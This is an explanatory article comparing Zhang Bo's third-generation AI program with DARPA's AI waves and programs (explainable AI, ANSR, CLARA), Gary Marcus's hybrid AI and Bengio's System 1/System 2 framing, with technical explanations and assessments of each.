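# Zhang Bo's third-generation AI compared with Western neurosymbolic and hybrid AI proposals

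## What is Zhang Bo's third-generation AI?

Third-generation AI is Zhang Bo's name for artificial intelligence that uses knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power together. Zhang, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that two traditions of AI have competed since 1956, one working from written-down knowledge and the other learning from data. He argues that each copies only one side of the human mind, and he expects AI that combines them to be safe, trustworthy, reliable and extensible.

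Zhang was born in 1935, earned a degree in automatic control at Tsinghua University in 1958, joined its staff the same year and became a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 1995, according to his faculty profile, *Bo ZHANG*. He was among the first scientists in China to turn to AI, in 1978, and he and his brother Zhang Ling developed a theory of how to solve a problem by moving between coarse and detailed descriptions of it. Zhang Yaqin, who is also at Tsinghua and often speaks about AI risk, is a different person.

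### The two traditions and the four elements

Symbolic AI draws conclusions from explicit rules and facts written as symbols. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, chained rules together to diagnose blood infections and choose antibiotics, and a doctor could follow its reasoning. Connectionism builds AI from neural networks, which consist of simple units joined by numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. Deep learning, the modern form of connectionism, uses networks with many layers. Neurosymbolic AI is any system that combines neural networks with symbolic representation or reasoning, and Zhang's program is one such proposal.

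Zhang, Zhu and Su (2020) give the fullest statement of the program in *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence"), a review article in a Chinese journal. An English version by Zhang, Zhu and Su (2023), *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence*, keeps the same central claim. They call symbolic AI the first generation and connectionism the second. They explain symbolic AI through the ingredients that let IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and connectionism through those that let Google's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

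| Element | Deep Blue (first generation) | AlphaGo (second generation) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Rules of play distilled from 700,000 master games and many endgames; 6,000 parameters tuned with chess masters | No expert knowledge, only the position on the board |
| Data | Not counted as an element | Games that a later version, AlphaGo Zero, played against itself |
| Algorithms | Alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot change the choice of move | Monte Carlo tree search, deep learning, reinforcement learning |
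| Computing power | A supercomputer checking 200 million positions a second | 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors |

Third-generation AI is meant to combine knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power. Zhang's scheme separates the earlier generations more neatly than their history supports. Deep Blue's rules came from recorded games, which are data by any ordinary definition, and AlphaGo's tree search descends from the search methods of symbolic AI. The scheme works better as a claim about which ingredient each generation relied on most.

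Zhang and colleagues see strengths on both sides. Simple symbols can be combined into complex ones, much as parts make up an object. Reasoning depends on this, and it also makes a symbolic system's conclusions readable. Knowledge also reduces the need for data. In inductive logic programming, a symbolic form of machine learning, the program looks for a logical rule that covers the positive examples, excludes the negative ones and agrees with a store of background facts. More background facts leave fewer candidate rules, so a few examples can be enough. But somebody has to write the knowledge down, and Zhang and colleagues compare building a usable store of common sense to a Manhattan Project. They also point out that chess, with fixed rules and nothing hidden, is the easiest kind of decision problem, and that people mostly make decisions with incomplete information.

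Their criticism of deep learning starts from its mathematics. Given many pairs of an input x and a correct output y, training selects, from the family of functions that a network can represent, the one with the smallest average error:

f* = argmin over θ of E[ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights and ℓ measures the gap between its output and the correct one. As examples accumulate, f* approaches the true relation between x and y only if the choice of network and error measure does not depend on the data, the sample is very large, and the sample is complete and free of noise. Real measurements are never both complete and free of noise. A network can therefore do very well on standard images (by 2015 Microsoft's had an error rate of 3.57% on ImageNet, against 5.1% for people) and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

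Zhang and colleagues add a second cause, which is that networks learn fragments that recur in pictures rather than meaningful parts. This cause matters more for their proposal. In one of the team's studies, a unit that an image network relied on to recognize birds responded to a small patch of a bird's head. It responded just as strongly to similar patches in adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that people see no change, and the network then labeled people, beer bottles and horses as birds.

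### The dual-space model

One of the two designs, the dual-space model, is loosely based on the brain. A vector space handles perception by turning a picture or a sound into a long list of numbers that record its features. A separate symbol space handles reasoning. Perception and reasoning work together seamlessly in the brain, and Zhang and colleagues expect that a computer that combined them in the same way would be both interpretable and robust, meaning that it would still work when inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or deliberately altered. They say the design needs three things.

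The first part of Zhang Bo's proposal is reasoning over a large body of knowledge. It borrows from Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson drew on text equivalent to 200 million printed pages. It broke the question down, searched for candidate answers, filtered them to about 100, gathered evidence for each, scored that evidence partly by the reliability of its source, and ranked the answers by confidence. The proposal aims to copy Watson's automatic conversion of messy text into structured knowledge, its scoring of uncertain facts, and its pooling of up to a hundred methods of reasoning. Watson shows that a machine can reason at scale over uncertain text, but it had no perception to connect to that reasoning, and making this connection is the hard part of the dual-space model.

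That connection runs into the symbol grounding problem: how a symbol inside a machine gets its meaning from the world. In a symbolic program the symbol "dog" means something only because programmers and users read a meaning into it. People acquire most of their basic concepts through the senses and through action. The proposed remedy is "raising", which lifts sensory information out of the vector space and into the symbol space under the guidance of knowledge. It would go roughly like this:

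1. A network turns the image into numerical features.
2. Knowledge about objects guides the learning, so that features group into meaningful parts such as legs, a head and a tail.
3. The parts combine into a concept of a dog that stays the same from one picture to the next.
4. The symbol "dog" attaches to that concept, and the symbol space can reason with it.

Zhang and colleagues support this with two pieces of their own work, neither of which completes the list. The triple generative adversarial network trains three networks together. A generator makes a picture for a given label, a classifier labels a real picture, and a discriminator tries to tell the resulting pairs from genuine labeled data. Training them together improves the classifier even when few pictures have labels. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the generator has learned prior knowledge of objects and equate this knowledge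 with the intrinsic meaning of a symbol. That is a large inference, because a network that draws a plausible dog on request has learned how dogs look, but the study has no symbol space that reasons with this knowledge.

The other study added a constraint to a six-layer vision network so that only a few units respond at once, which forces the network to keep the most representative features. After the network was trained on images of people, cars, elephants and birds against simple backgrounds, some units in its output layer responded to the outline of a whole face, car, elephant or bird. Such an outline is closer to a concept than a patch of a bird's head is. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method finds only wholes, not the parts and sub-parts that raising requires.

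The last requirement is action. They argue that a machine cannot learn concepts such as eating or sleeping from pictures alone and has to interact with its surroundings. Their tool is reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and learns a policy that maximizes the expected total reward. The value of a situation s is the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the situation that follows, V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)], with γ between 0 and 1. This breaks a long decision into a series of short ones. The method works very well in Go, where everything is visible, the rules are explicit and practice games are easy to generate. Performance often drops sharply when information is missing, and feeding expert knowledge into the process efficiently was an open problem in 2020.

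### The single-space model

The other design, the single-space model, drops the separate symbol space and does all its processing on vectors inside the neural network. This lets it use fast hardware and the full mathematical toolkit of deep learning, but knowledge must also be converted into vectors.

For words the standard technique is embedding. The version that Zhang and colleagues describe, called skip-gram, gives every word w a vector v_w and trains the vectors to predict which words c occur near it:

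p(c | w) = exp(v_c · v_w) / Σ_c′ exp(v_c′ · v_w)

The product v_c · v_w is large when the two vectors point the same way, and dividing by the sum over all possible context words turns the scores into probabilities. Training raises the probability of word pairs that occur together in a body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so words that are close in the space tend to be close in meaning. Because this match is only approximate, Zhang and colleagues call the result a quasi-semantic space. Similar methods can embed phrases, passages and knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts linking one thing to another.

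They used machine translation as an example of the benefits. A translation network predicts the target sentence one word at a time, based on the source sentence and the words it has already produced. By 2020 such networks made fewer errors than older methods, but they could still make serious mistakes that nobody could explain. The single-space model therefore depends on repairs to deep learning, and most of the article's technical material consists of such repairs.

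Some of them explain a network after training. The team attached adjustable gates to the channels of each layer and searched for the smallest sub-network that still gave nearly the same predictions, on the theory that this is where the decision happens. Zhang and colleagues are frank that explanations of this sort may not match what the network is really doing. They would rather build readability in, and they do it by changing what the network is trained to minimize. In slightly simplified form:

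L = −log p(y | x) + λ · L_I(φ(x), s)

The first term is the ordinary task loss, which shrinks as the network gives more probability to the correct answer y for input x. The second term, L_I, is an interpretability penalty that grows as the network's internal features φ(x) drift away from s, which represents topics that people can understand. The researchers extract these topics from text accompanying the images or videos. λ sets the penalty's weight.

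Suppose a network is learning to describe a video of someone chopping onions, and the accompanying text yields the topic "cooking". If the network produces the right description from features unrelated to cooking, its task loss is low but its penalty is high. Training therefore pushes it toward features that a person could read as "cooking", which make it easier to trace the cause of a wrong description. This is ordinary deep learning when λ is zero, and the network may sacrifice accuracy to keep its features readable when λ is very large. Whatever the value of λ, the knowledge can only influence training and isn't a rule that the finished system must obey, so this method uses knowledge much more weakly than a symbolic program does.

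Bayesian learning is another way to build knowledge into a system. It assigns each hypothesis h a prior probability, before any data, and updates it after seeing data d, so that p(h | d) is proportional to p(d | h) · p(h). Knowledge can go into the prior, and RegBayes, a method from the team, can also impose constraints written in logic. The system can also estimate how uncertain its predictions are. Zhang and colleagues thought this would matter more as networks grew to billions of weights, because many different networks can fit the same training data equally well but give different predictions on new cases. Exact prediction requires summing over every hypothesis, which takes so much computation that in practice researchers approximate it.

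A system for answering multiple-choice questions from textbooks comes closest to testing the whole single-space idea. One question, which comes with a diagram and a passage on plate tectonics, asks how many types of layers lie below the continental crust. The system embeds the words of the question and the passage, extracts features from the diagram with an image network, and uses keywords to pick out the relevant region of the diagram. It then merges everything into a single vector and chooses whichever of the answers "1", "2" and "3" has the nearest vector. It answered this question correctly, but Zhang and colleagues report that its overall performance on such questions was only slightly better than random guessing. They plausibly attribute the difficulty to words losing much of their meaning when they become vectors, and to visual features carrying little meaning to begin with.

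### The triple-space model

Zhang and colleagues propose pursuing both the dual-space and single-space models because they are uncertain about each. The dual-space model depends on how the brain works, which is poorly understood, and they cannot say whether meanings that a machine acquires by interaction would match human ones. The single-space model depends on how far better algorithms can fix the faults of deep learning, which is also uncertain. To pursue both, they propose a triple-space model with a space of raw features, a quasi-semantic space of embedded vectors, and a space of symbols. Information moves up from features toward symbols by raising and abstraction, and down from symbols toward features by embedding and projection.

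This is a reasonable way to spread research bets, but the design is very thin, consisting of a diagram and a few paragraphs at the end of the article. Zhang and colleagues do not specify what happens when the symbol space and the vector space disagree, or which takes precedence, and they built no system that contains all three spaces. In 2020 they had a collection of separate studies, each improving one property of one kind of network. Those studies are evidence that adding knowledge or structure can help a neural network, but they did not test whether the combined system would be interpretable and robust.

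### Zhang's view after ChatGPT

Large language models, which learn to predict text and can then converse and do many other tasks, reached the public with ChatGPT in November 2022. They had no separate symbol space or hand-built store of facts. Zhang assessed ChatGPT in a talk at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2023, which the newspaper Wenhui Bao reported in *浪潮翻涌，握住未来发展“金钥匙”* (2023). He called ChatGPT a step toward artificial general intelligence and saw "sparks" of it in the system. He said both earlier generations of AI could do only single tasks within limited domains, while ChatGPT handled many tasks in open domains and conversed much as people do. He did not call it general intelligence, because it had done this only in language.

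Zhang credited three advances: word embedding, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), and training models to predict the next word. In his view, because of them, models now process text as knowledge rather than as mere data. In 2020 the usual examples of knowledge were rules, logic and curated facts, although the article already treated text as a source from which to extract them. If text itself counts as knowledge, a language model trained on text already uses all four elements. It also looks a lot like the single-space model at enormous scale, since embedding and word-by-word prediction were the core of that design.

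Zhang was much less impressed with the reliability of the results. About a year before the talk, while ChatGPT was still a laboratory system, he had asked it for the words of the Tsinghua school song. ChatGPT made them up, and it kept doing so after he typed in the real lyrics and asked again several times. He concluded that such models give uncertain output and do not fix their errors even when corrected. He also complained that changing the prompt can completely change the answer, and that the model does not detect when it is wrong. The anecdote is good evidence of fabrication but weaker evidence of an inability to take correction, because a user's correction does not normally change a chatbot's weights. At the same talk, Zhang still described third-generation AI as something for China to develop, and he thought the way forward was to understand how generative models work internally.

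By October 2024, Zhang had shifted his emphasis to action. *AI's Next Leap* (2024), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reports that he stressed embodied AI, meaning AI that acts in the physical world, under the slogan of going from "say it" to "do it". This shift fits the 2020 argument that some concepts come only from interaction. In *How can China leverage its strengths in AI development?*, a video from the same month for the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, Du still introduces Zhang's views on limited computing power by listing the four elements.

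Zhang discussed the three generations of AI again on September 20, 2026, in a talk at his old school in Fuzhou. In *院士学长张钹返校，以AI哲思赋能附中育人新程*, the reporter Zhang Liqing (2026) paraphrases him as saying that the first generation used knowledge, the second used data but learned as a black box, and the third must combine knowledge and data to reach real understanding. He added that large models are a combination of the two, not simply big data. He also told the students that language models can talk but cannot do things, and described two ways to fix this. One is to add vision and action to language, and the other is to build a model of the world from video and then add language and action.

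Zhang does not assign large models to a generation in any of these reported remarks, but his statements fit best with placing them between the second and the third. By his own account, large models combine knowledge with data, which distinguishes them from the second generation as he defines it. However, they fall short of the results he wants from the third. In 2023 he found them unreliable and unable to recognize their own mistakes, and in 2026 he still described real understanding as what the third generation has to achieve. In his 2020 account, combining knowledge with data was supposed to produce reliability. Large language models have the combination without the reliability, and Zhang has not said in these remarks whether the combination or the results define the third generation.

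## How does it compare with DARPA's third wave of AI?

Like Zhang, the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, divides AI into three stages and expects the third to combine the first two. It calls the stages waves. John Launchbury, then director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, described them in a video in early 2017 and in the Technica Curiosa article *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*.

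### The three waves

In the handcrafted-knowledge wave, experts write their knowledge as rules. Launchbury's example is TurboTax, which applies rules that tax lawyers and accountants drew from the tax code. Such programs reason well about the facts people give them but struggle to perceive the world. In 2004 DARPA challenged teams to build cars that could drive themselves 150 miles through the desert. No car got further than eight miles, and the vision systems could not distinguish shadows from rocks. Five cars finished a year later, after teams began using machine learning.

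In the statistical-learning wave, engineers train a model on data. Launchbury explains neural networks geometrically. Each picture is a point in a high-dimensional space, where pictures of one face form a clump and the clumps for different faces wind around each other. Each layer of the network stretches and squashes the space, and training adjusts the layers until the clumps are separate. The resulting networks are excellent at perception, but identifying which clump a picture falls in does not explain why it belongs there.

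DARPA's goal is the contextual-adaptation wave, in which systems would build models that explain what they observe and use those models to deal with new situations. Launchbury wanted a system that could justify the label "cat" by pointing to ears, paws and fur, not just to a high probability.

He rated each wave on four abilities. *Powerful But Limited*, an undated set of slides by Prabhakar, DARPA's director at the time, defines perceiving as taking in rich and subtle information, learning as something a system does within an environment, abstracting as creating new meanings, and reasoning as planning and deciding.

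| Ability | Handcrafted knowledge | Statistical learning | Contextual adaptation (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Poor | Strong | Interprets the world through its own model |
| Learning | None | Strong, given enough data | Learns how to structure the model |
| Abstracting | None | None | May extend the model to new areas |
| Reasoning | Strong on narrow problems | Minimal | Uses the model to reason and decide |

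Launchbury's best example of the goal is handwriting recognition. A statistical system needs 50,000 to 100,000 samples to recognize characters well, while a person may need one or two. His alternative begins with a model of how a hand moves across a page. The system learns which movements form each digit. It then compares a new image with what each set of movements would produce and picks the closest match.

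The model needs less data because it includes knowledge of the strokes a hand can make, which excludes most of the patterns that an ordinary network would need data to rule out. Background facts also reduce the data needed in the symbolic learning that Zhang admires. But somebody has to supply the model of the hand. Launchbury expected later systems to learn the structure of such models for themselves, and he acknowledged that this would take a lot of work. Until they can, third-wave systems will still need some handcrafting.

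### Where the two schemes agree and differ

Zhang's first two generations nearly coincide with DARPA's first two waves. DARPA's strategy slides (DARPA, 2018) date handcrafted knowledge to the 1960s through the 1980s and machine learning from the 1990s onward, and Zhang also places the rise of connectionism in the 1990s. Statistical learning is a broader category than connectionism because it includes methods without neural networks. In practice, Zhang's second generation isn't strictly limited to connectionism either, since Zhang and colleagues list Judea Pearl, known for his work on probability and causation, among its major contributors.

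Launchbury and Zhang also make the same diagnosis. Launchbury showed an altered image of a panda that a vision system took for a gibbon. Zhang's team altered a photograph of the Alps. A network recognized the original with 94.39% confidence but labeled the altered version a dog with 99.99% confidence. Launchbury concluded of the two earlier waves, "We see the need to bring them together," and Zhang agrees.

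DARPA and Zhang disagree about what the third stage is. DARPA defines it by what a system can do, which is build explanatory models and adapt to context, and leaves the design open. Zhang also wants particular results, but he specifies that the system must use knowledge, and his dual-space model requires grounded symbols. Launchbury's handwriting system could therefore count as third-wave without a separate symbol space. A large language model arguably has all four of Zhang's elements, but to meet DARPA's definition it would still have to build models that explain what it observes, which is more demanding and harder to test.

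### Chronology and influence

The proposals appeared close together:

- **2014:** Researchers at Tsinghua began discussing the future of AI, as Zhang later recalled in Xinhua's *Chinese university aims to bring trust, resilience to next-generation AI* (2019).
- **2015:** Zhang produced a first version of third-generation AI, according to Tang (2020), in *On the next decade of artificial intelligence*. Tang Jie is also a computer scientist at Tsinghua.
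- **Probably 2016:** Prabhakar's slides already had the three waves and the four abilities.
- **Early 2017:** DARPA released Launchbury's video, which Opus Research's *DARPA's Latest Take on AI Illuminates the Course of Intelligent Assistance* (2017) covered on March 1.
- **2017:** DARPA launched its explainable AI program. Zhang published a three-page article on AI "in the post-deep learning era".
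- **September 2018:** DARPA announced AI Next, its campaign to develop the third wave.
- **Late 2018:** Zhang presented his framework publicly, with two routes toward it: theories inspired by the brain, and methods that fuse data with knowledge.
- **2019:** Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave a talk on moving from System 1 to System 2, the psychologists' labels for fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking.
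- **2020:** Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, set out his hybrid AI early in the year, and Zhang's full statement followed in September.

Tang presents Zhang's, DARPA's and Bengio's work side by side but does not claim that any of them drew on another. Neither the 2020 article, with 85 references, nor its English version, *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence*, with 93, cites a DARPA document. Launchbury's article does not mention Zhang. Both versions of the 2020 article cite Zhang's own 2017 piece. The Chinese version cites it to support a point about the gap between the features a network computes and the meanings people use, so at least this part of Zhang's program probably existed in writing by 2017.

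Parallel development is the most likely explanation, but the evidence for it is not strong. Zhang and a Tsinghua colleague gave the dates of 2014 and 2015 in retrospect, several years later. DARPA's waves had been public for more than a year when Zhang launched his framework, and people often absorb an idea without citing it.

Whether or not Zhang drew on DARPA's three waves, there is better evidence that he drew on work the agency had helped to pay for. Zhang and colleagues build their account partly on MYCIN, the medical program, and Watson, the quiz champion. DARPA's own histories of its funding list MYCIN among the agency's contributions to AI and Watson among the commercial results of its language research.

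### What each institution paid for

DARPA (2018) put AI Next at more than $2 billion over several years for "new and existing programs", so not all of the money was new, and much of it did not go to the third wave. More than 20 programs were trying to move beyond statistical learning, while more than 60 were applying AI in some way. Planned uses included vetting people for security clearances in a week and approving software for deployment in a day. DSIAC's *Algorithmic Warfare* (2019) reports that Peter Highnam, then DARPA's deputy director, named three thrusts: making second-wave systems more robust, finding new applications for them, and exploring the third wave.

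The campaign also funded more efficient hardware and defenses against manipulated inputs. Its purpose was military, and according to DARPA's *AI Next Campaign*, which marks the program as complete, the agency wanted machines that would work with soldiers as colleagues and vehicles that could carry out missions with little supervision.

Tsinghua's effort was basic research. In May 2019 Zhang opened a Center for Fundamental Theories within the university's AI institute, with his co-author Zhu Jun as director. Xinhua reported that the center would work on making AI understandable and robust enough for uses such as self-driving cars and surgery, recruit researchers from abroad and hold an annual meeting. The 2020 article acknowledges a grant from China's National Natural Science Foundation.

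As a result, Zhang's group produced separate studies of individual networks, while DARPA could pay some teams to invent methods, others to combine them into a working system, and another to try to break it.

### The explainable AI program

DARPA's explainable AI program was the first large test of the third-wave idea that a system should explain its decisions. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA*, Gunning described 11 development teams following three strategies. Some modified deep learning so that networks would learn features people can understand. Some built models with a more readable structure, such as a network of causes. Others treated a finished model as a black box and inferred a simpler model that behaves like it.

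Zhang's team worked on similar problems with its interpretability penalty and its search for small sub-networks, but DARPA paid more attention to the person receiving the explanation. In one DARPA task, a system flagged items in a mass of video and images, and an analyst had to decide which were worth reporting. In the other, an operator reviewed how a simulated drone had behaved and decided which future tasks to give it.

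Gunning planned to measure whether users found an explanation clear, whether they could then predict what the system would do, whether their decisions improved and whether they trusted the system to the right degree. An explanation can satisfy users without improving their decisions, so measuring these separately was a good choice. Zhang and colleagues describe no comparable tests with users. Gunning's program did not require symbolic methods, though. Three of the 11 teams listed deep learning as their approach, and only one listed probabilistic logic.

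### Joining networks and symbols: ANSR

DARPA came much closer to Zhang's method in June 2022 with Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, or ANSR. In the call for proposals, DARPA (2022) justified it in nearly his terms, arguing that machine learning lacks transparency and robustness, and that symbolic systems, which engineers can check, cope badly with real-world uncertainty. The agency also called the trend toward ever larger models unsustainable, five months before ChatGPT appeared.

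The call sketches how training might work:

1. The network adjusts its weights to fit the data.
2. A search procedure looks for a combination of known elements, such as equations or short programs, that reproduces the same data.
3. The system combines the two representations and measures how well they fit together.
4. The process repeats until the symbolic part stops changing.

DARPA's system would answer a question by going back and forth between the network and the symbols until it reached an answer consistent with both. Zhang's triple-space model has no such procedure for handling disagreement. However, DARPA offered this process only as an illustration and did not show that it always reaches an answer.

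"Grounding" also has nearly opposite meanings in the two programs. Zhang wants perception to give symbols their meaning, whereas ANSR's goal is for a network's representations to be "grounded in domain-specific symbols", which experts may already have defined. ANSR's approach is easier to build and check, but it leaves open how a machine could acquire a concept that nobody had written down.

DARPA had some evidence for the general approach. One earlier system learned a short, checkable program to control its actions and avoided crashes in an unfamiliar environment. Another used symbolic reasoning to correct a network's estimates of how objects were positioned, and in several cases its accuracy was 30–40% above the baseline.

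ANSR's final test was much harder. DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) describes a progression from games to a live exercise in which a machine carries out a reconnaissance mission without human help. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory was to evaluate the technology. Before the work began, DARPA set goals of a tenfold improvement over existing systems and a performance loss below 5% when testers changed the scene, for instance by altering how people and vehicles moved.

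Defense Department figures in Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) show about $47 million for ANSR across fiscal years 2023 to 2026. The budget fell from $19 million to $4 million in fiscal 2026. Forecast International attributed the drop to a reorganization and probably to the program nearing its end.

An independent study of such systems found more mixed results. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, tested models built with Scallop, a neurosymbolic programming library, on images and sound. The models were more dependable than pure neural networks on tasks that involved well-defined arithmetic and complex inputs, but not on all tasks. They typically needed less data only when some categories had far fewer examples than others. These results support adding symbols where the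 rules are already clear, but they give much weaker support to Zhang's expectation that combining symbols with neural networks will make AI robust in general.

### Building on logic: CLARA

DARPA's newest program, Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA), is meant to build logic into the learning itself. DARPA accepts that industry already combines the two traditions but objects to how it does so. *CLARA* (2026) describes the usual approach as tacking reasoning tools onto a large language model, which gives only weak assurance that the output is right.

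Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, offers the existing system DeepProbLog as evidence that this is possible. Suppose that a network sees two handwritten digits and the training data give only their sum. The network assigns probabilities p₁(a) and p₂(b) to the possible digits, and a rule of addition combines them:

P(sum = 7) = Σ p₁(a) · p₂(b), over all pairs with a + b = 7

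If the correct sum is 7, training raises this total, and the correction passes back through the rule into the network. The network can therefore learn to read digits without individual labels. The finished system still applies the rule, whereas Zhang's interpretability penalty only influences training. But the rule cannot guarantee that the network reads the digits correctly, and if it misreads a 4, the sum will be wrong even though the arithmetic is valid.

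The other obstacle is the size of the probability table. A full table for 600 true-or-false statements needs about 2⁶⁰⁰ entries, more than 10¹⁸⁰. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, 60 × 2¹⁰ entries are enough, or 61,440. This works only if the groups really are independent, which somebody has to know or discover.

CLARA's teams must produce answers that a computer can verify by proof, with error rates no higher than those of the best existing systems. They must combine at least one kind of machine learning with one kind of automated reasoning in the first phase and add another kind of machine learning in the second. DARPA (2026) caps each award at $2 million. A DARPA (2026) amendment moved the expected start to June 22, 2026, so the 15-month first phase should end in September 2027.

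## How does it compare with Gary Marcus's hybrid AI and with System 1 and System 2 framings?

Gary Marcus sees nearly the same problems as Zhang but is more definite about the solution. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he argues that reliable AI has to manipulate explicit symbols. Zhang would also accept a system that works entirely on vectors, if researchers can fix the faults of deep learning.

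### Marcus's four ingredients

Marcus's goal is "robust" AI, which can apply knowledge to a wide range of problems as dependably as an ordinary adult. His main example of a system that lacks this robustness is GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. When a prompt described six frogs on a log, then two leaving and three joining, GPT-2 gave the total as seventeen. When another described clothes left at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked up, GPT-2 placed them at "my mom's house". It gave the right kind of answer each time, first a number and then a place, but did not track the situation described.

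Marcus proposes four ingredients:

- A hybrid architecture joins deep learning, which learns well from large datasets, with operations on symbols, which represent abstractions well.
- Large-scale knowledge has to include abstract and causal facts. For example, if you break a bottle of liquid, some of the liquid will probably escape, whatever the size of the bottle or the kind of drink.
- Reasoning applies that knowledge to new situations.
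- Cognitive models are internal records of which people and things are present, what they are like and how they relate. The system updates these records as events unfold, much as a video game tracks a character's location and health.

Marcus expects a system to learn most of what it knows, rather than have people type it all in. He says CYC, a project Doug Lenat launched in 1984 to write common sense down in logic, took thousands of person-years and achieved little. Like Zhang, he sees entering knowledge by hand as a bottleneck.

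Zhang and Marcus differ more over cognitive models and the role of the senses. Zhang's 2020 designs represent features and symbols but have no component for tracking a changing situation. Zhang also strongly emphasizes grounding symbols in perception and action. Marcus doubts that richer input would have fixed GPT-2, and points out that blind children develop rich internal models without visual input. This is a fair objection to relying on vision, but it doesn't refute Zhang's broader claim that concepts come from experience, because blind children still touch, hear and act.

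### Copying a number

Marcus's simplest argument for symbols is a copying task. A network is trained to output four binary numbers unchanged: 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100. All four are even, so the last digit is always 0. The network learns these examples and correctly copies new even numbers such as 1100. But given 1111 it typically returns 1110, and given 1001 it returns 1000.

The cause lies in how such a network learns. Training changes each weight in proportion to the signal that passes through it:

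Δw = −η · δ · x

Here x is the incoming signal, δ measures how the error depends on the unit that receives that signal, and η sets the step size. The last input digit is 0 in every example, so x = 0 and the weights leading from it never change. The correct last output is also always 0, so training pushes that output toward 0 regardless of the input. Marcus reports that adding hidden layers does not help.

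A symbolic program would use the rule f(x) = x. The variable x can stand for any number, so the program binds it to 1111 and returns 1111, even if it has never processed an odd number before.

However, the network's answer also fits the data, because "copy the first three digits, then write 0" matches the four examples just as well as "copy everything". People choose the second rule because they assume that every position works the same way. An engineer can build in that assumption by using the same weights at every position, and the network will then copy odd numbers too. Marcus acknowledges that many such fixes exist. The example therefore proves that data alone can't always determine the intended rule and that something else is needed, but not that it must be a symbol.

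Marcus also draws on a 1999 experiment in which he and his colleagues found that seven-month-old infants could recognize a pattern such as "la ta ta" and extend it to new syllables. This is good evidence that the brain generalizes abstract patterns from little data, but weaker evidence of how it does so.

### Bengio's alternative

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized the terms System 1 and System 2 in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. System 1 is fast, automatic and associative, as when you recognize a friend's face. System 2 is slow, controlled and logical, and it needs working memory, as when you multiply 23 by 47 in your head.

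Yoshua Bengio applied these terms to AI in his 2019 talk. In Tang's summary, Bengio thought that deep learning mostly handled System 1 tasks and should now take on planning, logic and reasoning. The main technical difficulty was coping with situations that differ from the training data, which is also the difficulty in Marcus's copying task. Bengio proposed using attention, which lets a network give more weight to the relevant parts of its input, and some form of consciousness, which Tang considered the harder part.

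Bengio wanted to achieve all of this within deep learning. After debating Marcus in December 2019, he bet that variants of deep learning could achieve the "symbolic-like computation" that people may perform. Marcus quotes him as expecting such systems to share human limits, such as handling only a few levels of recursion, and to avoid the computation-heavy searches of classical symbolic AI. Marcus sympathized with Bengio's work on learning causes and splitting networks into modules, but did not think it would be enough.

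The dispute is fairly narrow, because Marcus accepts that a neural network could implement symbol manipulation without its designers realizing. If the parts of a successful network turned out to correspond to variables, bindings and operations, he would count it as a victory for both sides, and if none of them did, he would count it as a defeat for symbols. To test this, researchers have to work out what happens inside the network, because good performance alone doesn't show whether it manipulates symbols.

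### Where Zhang's designs fall

Henry Kautz, an American computer scientist, proposed a classification that makes the comparison more precise. The table lists the types from Kautz (2021), *The Third AI Summer*, and its last column matches them to Zhang's work.

| Kautz's type | How it works | Example | Closest part of Zhang's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| symbolic Neuro symbolic | Text becomes vectors, a network processes them, and text comes out | Ordinary deep learning for language | Single-space model, as in machine translation |
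| Symbolic[Neuro] | A symbolic program calls a network as a subroutine | AlphaGo | None; Zhang classes AlphaGo as connectionist |
| Neuro ; Symbolic | A network turns raw input into symbols for a reasoning program | Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which answers questions about pictures | Dual-space model |
| Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro | Symbolic rules supply the training examples | A network trained to solve integrals | None |
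| Neuro_Symbolic | Rules act as templates for structures inside the network | Logic Tensor Networks | Single-space model, loosely, where logic constrains learning |
| Neuro[Symbolic] | A network contains a symbolic reasoner and decides when to use it | Kautz's own proposal | Possibly the triple-space model |

The dual-space model is close to Marcus's position because it has a separate space where a program operates on symbols. Marcus cites the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner as a promising hybrid. The single-space model is closer to Bengio's position because it does all its processing on vectors, though Zhang puts more emphasis than Bengio on feeding in human knowledge. Zhang and colleagues recommend both routes, which puts them on both sides of the dispute between Marcus and Bengio, so success on either route would seem to support their position.

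Kautz's brackets also show which part controls the other. AlphaGo's search program calls its networks, while in Neuro[Symbolic] the network calls the reasoner. Neither part controls the other in Zhang's triple-space model, so it's hard to classify in Kautz's scheme.

Kautz prefers symbols to Bengio's vectors for deliberate reasoning because symbols allow efficient search. His example is a 2016 computer proof of a problem about Pythagorean triples, which took up 200 terabytes. However, the usual training method can't pass corrections back through a symbolic solver. Kautz thinks this hardly matters, because nobody would want to do that through a trillion steps of inference, and the network could learn from the solver's inputs and outputs in other ways.

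### Two spaces are not two systems

Zhang and colleagues distinguish perception from cognition rather than fast from slow thinking, and they cite neither Kahneman nor Marcus. Tang nevertheless encourages readers to equate Zhang's vector space with System 1 and his symbol space with System 2, by presenting Bengio's talk as support for Zhang's program and describing both as a move from perception to cognition.

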